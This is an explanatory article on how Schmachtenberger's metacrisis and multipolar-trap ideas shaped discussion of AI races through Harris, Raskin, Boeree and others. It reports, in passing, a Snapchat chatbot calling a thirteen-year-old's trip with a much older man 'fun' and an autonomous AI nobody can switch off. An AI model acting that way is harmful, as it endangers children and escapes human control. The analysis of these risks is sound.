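# Daniel Schmachtenberger's influence on how AI races are discussed: metacrisis, Moloch and multipolar traps

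## Schmachtenberger's argument and where its vocabulary comes from

Daniel Schmachtenberger is an American social philosopher who argues that the largest dangers facing humanity, among them climate change, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), are symptoms of a few shared causes, and that AI makes every one of them worse. He calls this overall situation the metacrisis. People often use his terms to discuss AI races, in which developers and states are under pressure to move faster and take less care because a rival might get ahead. Most of those terms are older than his use of them, and somebody who talks about "Moloch" may never have heard of him, so his influence is easy to overstate.

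According to Civilization Emerging's *Homegrown Humans*, Schmachtenberger was a founding member of the Consilience Project, which publishes essays on technology and society, and a co-founder of the company Neurohacker Collective. Jonah Wilberg writes in the overview *Metacrisis* that Schmachtenberger also set up the Civilization Research Institute with the philosopher of education Zak Stein. Much of his written work is on the project's and institute's websites, but most people encounter his argument in recorded conversations, some more than three hours long, and he puts it a little differently each time. He speaks about AI as a generalist and has told an interviewer that he is not an expert in it.

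### The multipolar trap

A multipolar trap is a situation in which each competitor acts in its own interest, all of them end up worse off, and none can stop alone. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) made the phrase popular in *Meditations on Moloch*. In his clearest example, a thousand identical fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out the whole profit. They all install filters that cost $300 a month to run, and each farm then earns $700. One owner switches his filter off and earns $999, while everyone else earns $699, so others copy him. By the time four hundred filters are off, the owners who stopped filtering earn $600, less than if everyone had kept filtering, and those who still filter earn $300. The owners then sign a pact to use filters, but one refuses and earns $999, and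 the others start to copy him.

Voluntary filtering breaks down because each owner earns more by switching his filter off. If *k* farms run without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each filtering farm earns 700 − *k*. An owner who switches off gains $299 whatever the others do, because he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution. Once more than three hundred farms have switched off, even those farms earn less than the $700 each made when all of them filtered, but any owner who switched back on alone would lose another $299.

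Alexander took the name and image of Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which portrays a civilisation as a monster with armies for fingers and windows for eyes. Alexander reads Moloch as the answer to the question of who keeps the system going if everyone hates it. No one does, and describing the system as a person makes it easier to see how little it resembles one.

Alexander took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom the idea of a dystopia without a dictator, which lasts even though every citizen, including the leaders, hates it. He imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. This example is less like the lake than the essay suggests. People in the shock country would happily stop if they were sure that everyone else was stopping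 too, so a believable announcement might be enough. An announcement would not be enough on the lake, because an owner who knows that all the others will filter still gains $299 by cheating.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that the essay seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that its outlook is much less bleak if they are 95% selfish. In the lake example, that change is too small to alter an owner's decision. Suppose he counts a neighbour's dollar as worth five cents of his own. Switching off his filter costs the other 999 farms a dollar each, which he counts as a loss of about $50, against his own gain of $299. He would leave the filter running only if he valued their dollars at about thirty cents or more. The objection therefore has some merit, but how much depends on the numbers in each case, and they are less clear for a race between AI companies.

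### How "metacrisis" changed its meaning

Wilberg traces the separate history of the other main term, "metacrisis". In 1970 the Club of Rome, a think tank best known for *The Limits to Growth*, wrote of a "meta-system of problems" that experts could not solve one at a time. In 2011 David Lane and Sander van der Leeuw described the financial, energy and climate crises as products of a single "social meta-crisis", which they blamed on how society organises innovation. Schmachtenberger's later argument about AI closely resembles theirs, though nothing in Wilberg's account suggests that he got it from them.

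The use of "metacrisis" that led to Schmachtenberger's developed through a series of conferences in the early 2010s between followers of two large philosophical systems, Ken Wilber's integral theory and Roy Bhaskar's critical realism. Their 2015 anthology, *Metatheory for the Twenty-First Century*, preferred the word to "polycrisis", the more common term for several crises that feed one another. The editors wanted a term that also covered the inner side of the crises, including how people make meaning, what they believe, and their religious and psychological lives. Stein contributed a chapter, and in his book *Education in a Time Between Worlds* and a later article he went further, treating the metacrisis as fundamentally educational, a failure to pass on the ability to make sense of the world and act in it.

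Schmachtenberger took no part in the conferences, but Wilberg thinks he came to the word through his long-standing interest in integral theory and his close work with Stein. He then used it with more emphasis on incentives and less on culture. He argues that a company that adopts a wiser culture and slows down for safety loses its market to one that does not, so better education and deeper values will not help much unless the competitive incentives also change. In a 2023 discussion with the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, who both put psychological causes first, Schmachtenberger agreed that those causes matter but doubted that teaching wisdom could work at scale while acting wisely remains a competitive disadvantage.

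It is harder to say how much of this comes from Alexander. Wilberg calls his influence likely and points to a 2020 video titled *Converting Moloch from Sith to Jedi*. The name itself is good evidence, since Alexander coined the use of "Moloch" to mean a coordination failure, economists' general term for parties missing an outcome they would all prefer. Schmachtenberger could still have picked it up second-hand.

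### Generator functions and attractors

Schmachtenberger uses "generator function" to mean an underlying cause that keeps producing catastrophic risks. Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* lists two. One is rivalry: "Rivalrous (win-lose) games multiplied by exponential technology self terminate." The other is that human systems consume the substrate they depend on, above all the living world, and grow more fragile as they do. Elsewhere he counts exponential technology, meaning technology that speeds up its own improvement, as a third function instead of a multiplier on the first.

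Early on, he explained the rivalry part of his argument on the podcast Future Thinkers. He argued that groups competing to win harm each other on purpose and, as a side effect, harm what they share, such as forests or reliable information. People have always done this. With catapults the damage stayed local, but if the power to do harm keeps multiplying on a planet of fixed size, it must at some point exceed what the planet can take. He gave Facebook as an example of a company caught up in this, and listed "Tristan" among the reasons people had begun to understand such platforms. He evidently meant Tristan Harris, whose Center for Humane Technology hosted Schmachtenberger on its podcast in 2021, so ideas were moving in both directions.

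In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, Schmachtenberger argues that technology breaks a balance found in nature, where predators and prey improve together. Mutations occur in both lions and gazelles, and when lions get a little faster, they eat the slow gazelles and leave the fast ones to breed. But people can invent a better tool in a fraction of the time a species needs to adapt. If lions became a thousand times faster within a generation, they would eat every gazelle and then starve. He credits the philosopher Forrest Landry with helping him see this.

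Rutt, playing the sceptic, asks why ordinary reform would not be enough. A government could tax carbon at $50 a ton, rising by $10 a year to $200, and put a matching tariff on imports from countries that refuse to do the same. Schmachtenberger answers that the companies a law would hurt can outspend the people who want it, and that countries face a trap of their own. If the United States taxed Chinese goods, Brazil or Russia would buy them instead, and American voters would tire of falling behind. He presents this as proof that reform cannot work even in principle. The argument does not prove that, because whether such a tariff would work depends on how much trade bypasses it, which one would have to measure.

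His list of generator functions also changes. Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors* gives perverse incentives, broken feedback loops and short-term decision-making as examples alongside rivalry, and changes "all" catastrophic risks to "[almost] all". In 2022 he told Nate Hagens, a former Wall Street financier who hosts the podcast The Great Simplification, that generator functions and the "superorganism", Hagens's picture of a world economy that nobody steers, were probably the same thing seen from different perspectives. A year later he traced everything to one cause, the pursuit of narrow goals. Someone proposing a theory of shared causes should be able to say how many there are. Every version includes the claims that competition turns new power into new harm and that fixing one risk leaves only a little time before the next one arrives.

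Schmachtenberger describes where this leads in terms of attractors, a word from complexity science for the states a system tends to settle into. One is breakdown, in which the traps go on unchecked until some catastrophe ends them. The other is a power strong enough to stop every trap by force, and too strong for anything to check. He usually calls the pair chaos and oppression, or catastrophes and dystopias. Each results partly from attempts to escape the other. For example, people who fear catastrophe will hand over power to prevent it. His "third attractor" is a stable future that avoids both, with enough coordination to prevent global disasters and enough checks and balances to prevent tyranny.

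### The argument about AI

The fullest statement of what these ideas mean for AI is Schmachtenberger's May 2023 conversation with Hagens on The Great Simplification. He proposes that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that the goals people pursue are narrow, covering a few measures for a few beneficiaries over a short time. Pursuing a narrow goal tends to harm whatever it leaves out. For example, an aid agency that has to report how many people it fed has little reason to measure the harm its fertiliser did to the sea.

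A tool that serves such goals soon stops being optional. He illustrates this with a thought experiment about the plough. One people reveres the buffalo and refuses to castrate it, yoke it and whip it along a furrow. Neighbouring peoples plough with buffalo, so they have more food, raise more children and survive the hard years. Eventually only the ploughing peoples are left. He calls such a technology "obligate", meaning that anyone who refuses it loses unless they have an equally strong alternative.

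Schmachtenberger treats AI as a special case because it improves so many other technologies. Having a nuclear weapon does not make its owner better at bioengineering, but computation helps with bioengineering, drones, propaganda, nuclear weapons and the design of chips for more computation. The same search that finds a medicine can also find a poison. A developer who builds a capability for one good purpose makes it easier for everyone else to use it for any purpose. He therefore says that "AI is not a risk within the meta crisis. It is an accelerant". He makes an exception for a fully autonomous AI that pursues its own goals and that nobody can switch off, which he counts as one of the risks.

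Hagens worries that greater efficiency would make matters worse too. He cites the Jevons paradox, the observation that people who use a resource more efficiently often end up using more of it. Since 1990, he says, energy efficiency has risen by 36% and energy use by 63%. Those figures don't show that the efficiency gains caused the increase in use, because population and incomes also grew. Schmachtenberger gives a simpler example, which is that if AI cuts the cost of extraction, companies will open mines that were previously unprofitable.

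Schmachtenberger argues that a company's good intentions hardly change how it behaves in a race. He says people who see mainly the opportunity in a technology move first, while people who see the risks spend time and money on analysis. The second group sometimes decides not to build the technology, and then it understands the risks but has no influence. The first group gets the users and the revenue, and then the lobbyists. Good intentions can even speed up the race, when each developer decides that it had better win because it is the ethical one. OpenAI, he recalls, began as a non-profit worried about DeepMind's lead, and Anthropic split off from OpenAI over safety, took $300 million from Google and ended up in much the same race. He wrongly calls OpenAI a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft, which was a large investor but did not own it. The broader pattern is real enough, but we can't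 tell from two companies joining a race how much faster or more careless it would have been without their founders' worries, and we would need to know that before concluding that intentions hardly count.

Governments could in principle slow everyone down together. Schmachtenberger accepts that agreement is a way out of a multipolar trap, and that the law can enforce an agreement within a country, as when a state stops loggers from felling a national forest. But nobody can enforce an agreement between countries, and neither side can easily tell whether the other is cheating. So each government hesitates to regulate its own companies because it fears that China or another rival won't do the same.

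He distinguishes intelligence from wisdom. Suppose someone tells a very powerful AI to increase economic output. War and addiction can both raise output, so they add measures of inequality, carbon and a hundred other things. The list will always omit something that matters, and a strong enough optimiser will sacrifice it. He defines wisdom as the difference between what one would do by following the best list of measures and what one ought to do. In practice, it mostly means restraint. His favourite example is the Sabbath. Without a common day of rest, whoever works seven days a week gets ahead and everyone else has to follow, but a strict enough law frees everyone from that pressure. He concludes that only a group whose own aim is the flourishing of all life could safely build ever more general AI, which rules out companies answering to shareholders and states competing with other states.

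The argument has some force as a case for going slower, but it is a weak guide to building anything. Schmachtenberger defines wisdom as whatever escapes measurement, so it is hard to see how anyone could check whether an institution had it. He admits that putting it into practice is the difficult part and that the odds do not look good. The ending also blurs Wilberg's contrast between inner and outer accounts of the metacrisis. After hours on incentives, he closes by endorsing the physicist David Bohm's view that the root of the trouble is a mind that sees parts instead of wholes, a view that would have fit in the 2015 anthology.

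### What each man wants from AI

Alexander describes nearly the same trap and hopes that AI will end it. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the passage where Alexander says so explicitly. Alexander writes that "the opposite of a trap is a garden", and that a garden needs a Gardener powerful enough to overrule all competition and good enough to use that power for human values. He reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as showing that such a Gardener is within reach. He admits that perfect coordination risks a Stalin, but says complete freedom leaves people in every trap. Carlsmith thinks Alexander ends up choosing to risk a Stalin.

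To Schmachtenberger, the Gardener looks like the second bad attractor. He told Hagens on The Great Simplification that a central AI running the world would be a dystopia of its own, with a single point of failure and nothing to hold it in check. He would let AI help people deliberate and coordinate, much as the printing press helped democracy, but he does not want it to rule. If companies and states build the Gardener while racing one another, he expects it to serve whatever narrow goals they were racing for. Much of the disagreement depends on how far ahead the leading developer is. A developer years ahead might take the time to get the Gardener's values right, which would make Alexander's hope at least coherent. If rivals are only a few months behind, the developer is caught in the multipolar trap before the Gardener can end it.

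Schmachtenberger and Alexander both assume that competition on the largest scale has to end, but some of their critics do not. Carlsmith asks how badly goodness does in competition, and how well minds smarter than ours might coordinate without being forced to. The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *Earth a Status Report*, a post prompted by a request to comment on Alexander's essay. He argues that large systems rot, that competition between them is the only robust cure found so far, and that a world government could also rot, with no rival left to replace it. This objection applies directly to Alexander's Gardener. It also bears on the third attractor, for which Schmachtenberger has specified checks and balances but not yet a mechanism.

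## How the Center for Humane Technology took up the argument

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and the technologist Aza Raskin are co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against products built to exploit their users' psychology. Many people first heard of them through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about social media. On 25 June 2021 the Center's podcast, Your Undivided Attention, released an interview with Schmachtenberger as its thirty-sixth episode, *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger*. In the episode notes, the Center's staff called him a "friend and mentor" of Harris and said they looked forward to using his "key frames" in future episodes. This is a clear acknowledgment of his influence, but it doesn't establish which of his ideas they went on to use.

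The notes cover the metacrisis, the generator functions and the attractors, with examples suited to people worried about their phones. People who fight elephant poaching without dealing with hunger may push poachers towards rarer animals, and fact-checkers may deepen polarisation. The notes list attention with the biosphere among the things humans depend on and wear out. The attractors are chaos, which here means Western governments failing to check the market, and oppression, which means China's digital authoritarianism. The proposed way between them is an educated public "enabled by humane technology", which gives the Center's cause a central place in the theory.

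Schmachtenberger also argued to the Center that after the Second World War the superpowers managed the danger of nuclear war through the Bretton Woods economic agreements, the United Nations and the threat of mutual destruction. He thinks those arrangements are no longer adequate because more countries have nuclear weapons, non-state groups have catastrophic weapons, and humanity is running into planetary limits.

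By then the two men had known each other for years. In Civilization Emerging's *How Social Media and Ai Hijack Your Brain*, a podcast from around 2018, Schmachtenberger interviewed Harris and mentioned that they had been discussing these subjects for a couple of years. Harris already had an argument about races. Attention is finite, he said, and Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat all make money by capturing it, so each has to use more aggressive methods than the last. He called this the "race to the bottom of the brainstem" and has since said that he saw it in 2013. He told Schmachtenberger that he had learned a different point from him, that personalised feeds leave people without a common picture of reality. Harris seems to have had his argument about races before they became friends. The two later presented their ideas to a much larger audience in The Joe Rogan Experience's *Tristan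 Harris & Daniel Schmachtenberger*.

### "The AI Dilemma"

In January 2023 people inside the AI companies phoned Harris and Raskin. They said a large jump in capability was coming, the race between companies was out of control, and somebody needed to alert Washington and the public. Harris told Hagens on The Great Simplification in 2026 that he had not really been following AI before those calls. He and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people and turned what they heard into a talk, "The AI Dilemma", which they gave in New York, Washington and San Francisco. They invited national security and White House officials, media contacts and people who knew them from *The Social Dilemma*. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the recorded version, which dates from shortly before GPT-4's release. In *Spotlight*, a follow-up episode of the podcast, Harris, Barcay and Raskin describe that audience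 as "influential technologists".

Harris and Raskin began with three rules. The first is that whoever invents a technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities, as when mass-produced cameras created a need for a legal right to privacy. The second is that if the technology confers power, it starts a race. The third is that if the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, and no single racer can stop it. Raskin added that this was what *The Social Dilemma* had really been about.

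Most of the talk applies that older argument to AI. Social media was humanity's "first contact" with AI, since an algorithm chose what billions of people saw, and humanity lost. Generative AI is the second contact. The companies that once raced for attention would now race for intimacy, each wanting users to confide in its chatbot. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook. Snapchat had just put a chatbot at the top of its users' contact lists. When Raskin posed as a thirteen-year-old and described a planned trip with a man eighteen years older, the chatbot replied that the trip sounded like a lot of fun.

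They also argued for acting quickly, while AI was not yet as entangled with everything else as social media was. Reformers had come too late to social media, they said, because children's friendships, journalism and election campaigns already depended on it. Harris said that an eighteen-year-old without a Snapchat or Instagram account does not exist socially. Schmachtenberger would call such a technology "obligate".

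The comparison works well for chatbots that compete to be a lonely person's best friend, because someone who spends the evening with one isn't spending it with another. It works less well for the voice cloning and automated hacking that fill much of the talk, because a single company with no rivals could create those dangers by giving everyone the capability. The third rule is also too strong. Chip makers have raced for decades without agreeing to slow down, and the result has mostly been better chips. The race on Alexander's lake ended badly because each owner saved money by damaging his neighbours' fish. The rule needs some condition like this, that competitors get ahead by harming others. Harris and Raskin illustrate that condition repeatedly but never state it.

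They asked companies to slow the public release of large language models, but not research. Suggestions they had heard included requiring developers to check who was getting access to a model and holding them liable for what it did if it leaked. They wanted the companies to negotiate an agreement. They disputed the objection that America would then lose to China, arguing that Chinese developers were copying openly released American models, so slower releases would slow China too. If they were right, the United States was not in a multipolar trap on this point, because it would gain by holding back even if China did not.

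Neither speaker mentions Schmachtenberger, but the talk strongly resembles his arguments. In October 2022, a few months earlier, he had said on The Great Simplification that when a technology gives somebody an advantage, others re-engineer it and use it themselves, "so you get these kind of races". Raskin warned that people who tackle addiction or disinformation separately will be playing whack-a-mole and never reach the "generator functions", Schmachtenberger's term. Harris cited the United Nations and Bretton Woods as the institutions that helped humanity through the nuclear age, the same pair as in episode 36.

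However, Harris had been talking about an arms race for attention for years, and he could have noticed on his own that powerful technologies start races. Schmachtenberger may also have taken some of the ideas from Harris, who called AI "an arms race to strengthen every other arms race" some weeks before Schmachtenberger gave Hagens his long account of AI as an accelerant. The rules are therefore best described as similar to Schmachtenberger's ideas, not as taken from them, though the speakers had plainly absorbed some of his vocabulary.

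### Credit after the fact

In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) came even closer to Schmachtenberger's scheme. He described two ways of distributing the power of AI. "Let It Rip" means giving it to everyone, and probably leads to chaos, with floods of deepfakes, more hacking and dangerous biology in the hands of bad actors. "Lock It Down" means giving it to a few companies or states, and probably leads to dystopia. On the narrow path between them, power comes with matching responsibility.

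These closely match Schmachtenberger's two bad attractors and his third, but the narrow path is much more modest than the third attractor. Schmachtenberger had called for a new cultural enlightenment, while Harris proposed product liability, whistleblower protections and limits on manipulative AI companions for children as first steps. The published text thanks six people by name, including the former poker professional Liv Boeree, but not Schmachtenberger.

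Harris said in the talk that no spiritual tradition defines wisdom without restraint. A year later he told Hagens on The Great Simplification that he had been quoting "Daniel". So at least one line in the talk was Schmachtenberger's, though readers of the published version couldn't have known that. The missing credit in "The AI Dilemma" is therefore weak evidence that Harris and Raskin thought of the rules by themselves, but it doesn't show that they borrowed them either.

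Harris acknowledged Schmachtenberger's influence most explicitly in the same interview, which Hagens recorded on 4 March 2026. He said he was "channeling" someone he and Hagens had both learned a great deal from. Schmachtenberger likes to quote the inventor Charles Kettering's remark that a problem well stated is half solved, which gave episode 36 its title. Harris then stated the problem as he saw it. There is an arms race for AI, AI "arms every other arms race", and the race pushes everyone into shortcuts, so developers release the most powerful technology ever made under the greatest pressure to skimp on safety.

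Strictly, Harris credits Schmachtenberger only for the Kettering quotation, and uses the race as an example of a problem well stated. But he says he is channelling Schmachtenberger and then makes an argument that Schmachtenberger also makes, so he presumably sees a connection between them. It seems fair to count this as documented influence on how Harris presents the race, while leaving open who first thought of which ideas.

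The other things Harris credits to Schmachtenberger in the interview are maxims. One is that it is "enlightenment or bust", and another is that nobody can have the power of gods without their wisdom, love and prudence. Harris said he always comes back to these "essence quotes". He credits other people freely too, and told Hagens that Hagens had taught him to see AI as replacing oil as the driver of economic growth.

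### *The AI Doc*

By the time of that interview, Harris was promoting the film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. In it, the director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks AI's critics, enthusiasts and builders what kind of world his child will grow up in. He first hears how AI might go wrong, up to human extinction. His wife then sends him to find some hope, and he meets people who expect wonderful things from AI. Finally, he questions three heads of AI companies, who do not reassure him.

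Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, two of the producers of *The AI Doc*, had made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. In the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, Wang recalls listening to hundreds of hours of the Center's podcast during the pandemic and then getting in touch with Raskin. Harris says he and Raskin met the filmmakers because the filmmakers had listened to the episodes with Schmachtenberger and with Audrey Tang, the Taiwanese digital minister. After ChatGPT came out, the Center's founders asked Kwan and Wang how much they knew about what was coming, which led to the idea of a film. Kwan recruited another producer, Ted Tremper, by sending him "The AI Dilemma".

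Kwan also says he learned from Schmachtenberger that the world's crises are interlocking, and that people cannot solve any of the others unless they solve the crisis of communication and coordination. That idea has stayed with him for "the past four or five years", which would fit with him hearing it on episode 36. He told Den of Geek, in *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*, that *The Social Dilemma* and Harris's warnings had also drawn him to the subject.

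Kwan has changed the idea in using it. He worries about polarisation, where Americans on the left and right fight each other and nothing gets done, while people with money and influence do as they like. He therefore wanted a film in which both optimists and pessimists would recognise themselves. But polarisation is a different problem from a multipolar trap. The owners on Alexander's lake agree completely about the pollution and still switch off their filters. Even if every voter and AI executive left the cinema with the same fears, the companies would still need a way to trust or check one another. Harris hopes that the shared fear would itself make cooperation the rational choice.

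Kwan, Wang and others on the film have also tried to coordinate people in their own industry. They started the Creators Coalition on AI and brought together the leaders of Hollywood's labour unions to discuss how AI was affecting their members' jobs.

It is unclear whether Schmachtenberger appears in the film. The widely circulated cast list has 27 interviewees, including Harris, Raskin, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but not him. That list is incomplete, since it omits Boeree, who does appear, and Tremper says the team interviewed more than forty people on camera. Schmachtenberger's documented influence is on one producer's outlook and on how the filmmakers came to know the Center.

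Harris and Raskin wanted the film to do for AI what *The Day After*, a television drama about nuclear war, had done in 1983, when more than 100 million Americans watched it on one night. *The AI Doc* opened at the Sundance festival on 27 January 2026 and in American cinemas on 27 March. Rotten Tomatoes counted 86% of 57 reviews as positive, with an average rating of 7.4 out of 10, and Metacritic scored it 65 out of 100 from ten reviews. The recorded box office is $1.3 million, or very roughly a hundred thousand tickets. That is far below the audience for *The Day After*, or the 100 million people whom Wozniak credited to *The Social Dilemma*, though the figure may cover only the first days and leaves out anyone who watched at home.

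### What Harris kept and what he left out

By 2026 Harris could make the argument about incentives and races using almost none of its original vocabulary. In an interview on the podcast Modern Wisdom, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he called the fundamental problem "unhealthy competition", which describes a multipolar trap without using the term. His example was Anthropic, which would lose users, investors and its place in discussions with policymakers if its models were weaker than its rivals' or came out later.

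Neither "The AI Dilemma" nor the published TED talk contains the words "Moloch" or "metacrisis". Harris spoke more freely with Hagens, whose listeners know the terms. He praised Hagens's "meta crisis work", and in the automatic transcript he deplores "mooch and unhealthy competition" and "optimization for narrow goals". He very probably said "Moloch", since the software also turned "Anthropic" into "philanthropic". Schmachtenberger uses the phrase about narrow goals to describe what he sees as the heart of where humanity has gone wrong. Harris evidently still knows the theory and leaves most of it out for a general audience.

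The Center still uses a narrower version of the metacrisis argument. In its *What Do We Mean by Human Tech?* (2026), Raskin and his fellow co-founder Randy Fernando trace the harms of technology to common roots in how companies design, develop and deploy it. Whac-A-Mole is again the image for dealing with the harms one by one. Schmachtenberger's claim reaches far beyond technology companies. The Center's version is easier to defend because one could change a product's design or business model and see whether several of its harms decline together, while nobody can run that test on a civilisation.

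Harris has also dropped the pessimism about reform that Schmachtenberger expressed to Rutt. He told Hagens on The Great Simplification that 35 American states restrict phones in schools and 28 regulate political deepfakes. He thinks the AI race was avoidable. When DeepMind started, around 2011, it had no credible rival, and he believes it might have become something like CERN, the shared European physics laboratory, if Elon Musk and others had not founded OpenAI out of distrust of Google. Schmachtenberger would presumably answer that somebody else would soon have started a rival. Harris's school-phone example does little to rebut him, because a state that keeps phones out of its classrooms loses nothing to a neighbour that allows them. Harris's better example is the Montreal Protocol, under which some 190 countries agreed to protect the ozone layer, because it did require governments to hold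 back together.

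## Liv Boeree, Nate Hagens and the systems-thinking podcasts

Liv Boeree is one of the six people Harris thanked in the published text of his TED talk. She studied astrophysics, won major titles as a professional poker player, and retired from poker in 2019. She now makes videos and podcasts about competition that leaves everyone worse off. She was a keen reader of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well where many people knew Alexander's essay, so she could have learned about Moloch without Schmachtenberger.

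### Moloch before March 2023

Boeree told the history of the Moloch idea in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Liv Boeree*, released on 24 August 2022. She began with the legend of an ancient cult that sacrificed its children to Moloch for victory in war, then turned to the 1927 film *Metropolis*, whose hero sees a machine that kills its workers as Moloch, and then to Ginsberg's poem. She credited Alexander with bringing Moloch into game theory and said his essay might be her favourite piece of writing. Her first video on the subject was nearly a year old by then, so it came out in about autumn 2021, some eighteen months before she published a conversation with Schmachtenberger.

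That video was about Instagram's beauty filters. Boeree noticed that filtered photographs of her got more likes, and that after seeing them she no longer liked the originals. Other influencers told her the filters made them feel terrible too, but they each had a reason to keep using filters as long as they thought their rivals did. Boeree's other favourite illustration is a stadium where a few people at the front stand up for a better view. Everyone behind them then has to stand too, and they all end up with tired legs and no better view than before.

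In the same interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Boeree called Moloch a "generator function" of existential risk and credited Schmachtenberger with the phrase, saying "I got that from him". She also credited him with the distinction between a complicated system, which one can take apart and put back together, and a complex one, which one can't. She thus combined Alexander's Moloch with Schmachtenberger's claim that many dangers have one source. But she said Moloch does not drive every risk, since an asteroid, for example, has nothing to do with competition. She thought the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, was potentially an example of Moloch.

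Elsewhere in the interview, Boeree made points that resemble Schmachtenberger's argument without naming him. She described nuclear powers as poker players with weapons for chips, and warned that on a finite playing field somebody will eventually make a bet that breaks the table. Schmachtenberger had long argued that win-lose games end in self-destruction as the players grow more powerful. She could have learned this from him, but as a poker player who worries about nuclear war, she might well have thought of it herself.

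### "Misalignment, AI & Moloch"

Their conversation came out on 30 March 2023 as the first episode of Boeree's podcast, Win-Win. Schmachtenberger's website, Civilization Emerging, lists it as *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*. The YouTube version, *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism* (2023), links to both Alexander's essay and Schmachtenberger's work.

The most detailed account of the discussion is a machine-written summary, *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*, which does not distinguish between the two speakers. Their earlier work makes some points fairly easy to attribute. The opening explanation of Moloch, which uses beauty filters as an example, follows Boeree's videos. So does "Omnia", her name for a benevolent opposite of Moloch, which she had described to Fridman the year before. The metacrisis, the two bad attractors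 and the third attractor are Schmachtenberger's ideas.

The discussion starts with traps that produce results nobody wants. Countries arm themselves because they fear being defenceless, and fishing fleets overfish because each expects the others to do it anyway. It then turns to why such traps are more dangerous now. Earlier civilisations collapsed one at a time, but a global economy can fail everywhere at once. The arrangements that prevented another world war also encouraged growth and trade, which made countries more dependent on one another and put more pressure on the environment.

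The conversation's boldest idea is that capitalism already behaves like a misaligned superintelligence, so people can see what misalignment looks like before a superintelligent machine exists. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, because nobody told it to value anything else. In the comparison, the market turns forests, labour and ideas into capital instead. It uses the intelligence of everyone who works in it and adjusts through prices and profits without anyone in charge.

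This comparison does not fit the multipolar trap well. On Alexander's lake, a thousand farms earn $700,000 a month between them if they all filter their waste, and nothing if none of them do. A system that was good at turning the lake into capital would install the filters. The farmers fail to maximise even their own profits, whereas the paperclip machine fully achieves the wrong goal. The remedies also differ. An enforceable agreement would solve the farmers' problem, but it would not stop a single owner from making money by poisoning a town downstream. A government would have to tax him or make him pay for the damage. AI companies may face both problems. They have a reason to sign a pact if neglecting safety mostly hurts them, but if it mostly hurts other people, they could cooperate perfectly and still neglect it.

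In the Hear This Idea episode *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, host Fin Moorhouse raised another difficulty. If companies resemble dangerous AI systems, he asked Boeree, why hasn't one taken over the world? He suggested that companies learn slowly, from crude signals such as quarterly profits, and become clumsier as they grow. The show notes cite a study of more than 23,000 public companies by the physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West, who found that profit per employee falls as companies add employees. Boeree replied that regulation had kept companies in check, and that they were doing well partly by using up oil and rare materials that later generations will need. But she agreed that AI systems might not have the same weakness, since many of a large company's inefficiencies come from its people. If so, companies are a poor guide to how much harm a capable agent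 with the wrong goal could do, even though they illustrate fairly well what it means to have the wrong goal.

The conversation's account of AI is close to the one Schmachtenberger gave Hagens seven weeks later, in which AI is an accelerant. AI developers work in the market that the speakers have just called misaligned, which rewards whoever releases a product first and leaves others to bear the harm. A harmful business that adopts AI does the same harm more efficiently. On Hear This Idea, Boeree gave the example of drug dealers using AI to sell more meth.

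The speakers want technologists to work through the arguments about risk before they build, and to connect that work to whoever governs the technology. They want governments and companies to cooperate across borders and take precautions where the damage might be permanent. They also want society to agree on what technology ought to reward. That last goal is by far the hardest, and slowing a race may not require it. By Boeree's figures, the world has gone from about 60,000 nuclear weapons to about 13,000, largely through treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the early treaties without agreeing on what a good society was.

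### Taking Moloch to new audiences

Boeree had started applying Moloch to AI in public before that conversation. Two weeks earlier, on 16 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, released the episode *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023), which has chapters on Moloch, Win-Win and the acceleration of AI. In May she and Harris spoke on stage at a Summit conference about the incentives behind climate change, polarisation, nuclear proliferation and the race to AGI.

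Boeree's TED talk, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, went online on 9 November 2023. It moves from beauty filters and sensational news to AI companies that sacrifice safety to stay ahead. She points to past treaties as proof that people can escape such traps, and to Anthropic's scaling policy, which ties stronger safety measures to more capable models, as a start. She asks the heads of AI companies to compete on safety instead. When she posted the talk for discussion in *TED talk on Moloch and AI*, a researcher who works on AI alignment and game theory praised nearly all of it but questioned that appeal. The researcher wrote that a chief executive who refused to race might lose the job, so what leaders would lose by refusing may matter more than how willing they are to refuse.

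The objection follows from Boeree's own definition of a trap, and she came close to accepting it in January 2024, talking to the cardiologist Eric Topol in *Liv Boeree* (2024). She distinguished the mindset of the people building AI from the situation they are in. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". The remark reminded Boeree of herself in her twenties, when she needed a killer instinct to win at poker. She said that attitude is fine in a game everyone has chosen to play, but not in someone building AGI. But even perfectly enlightened leaders would have to worry that a less careful rival might build it first.

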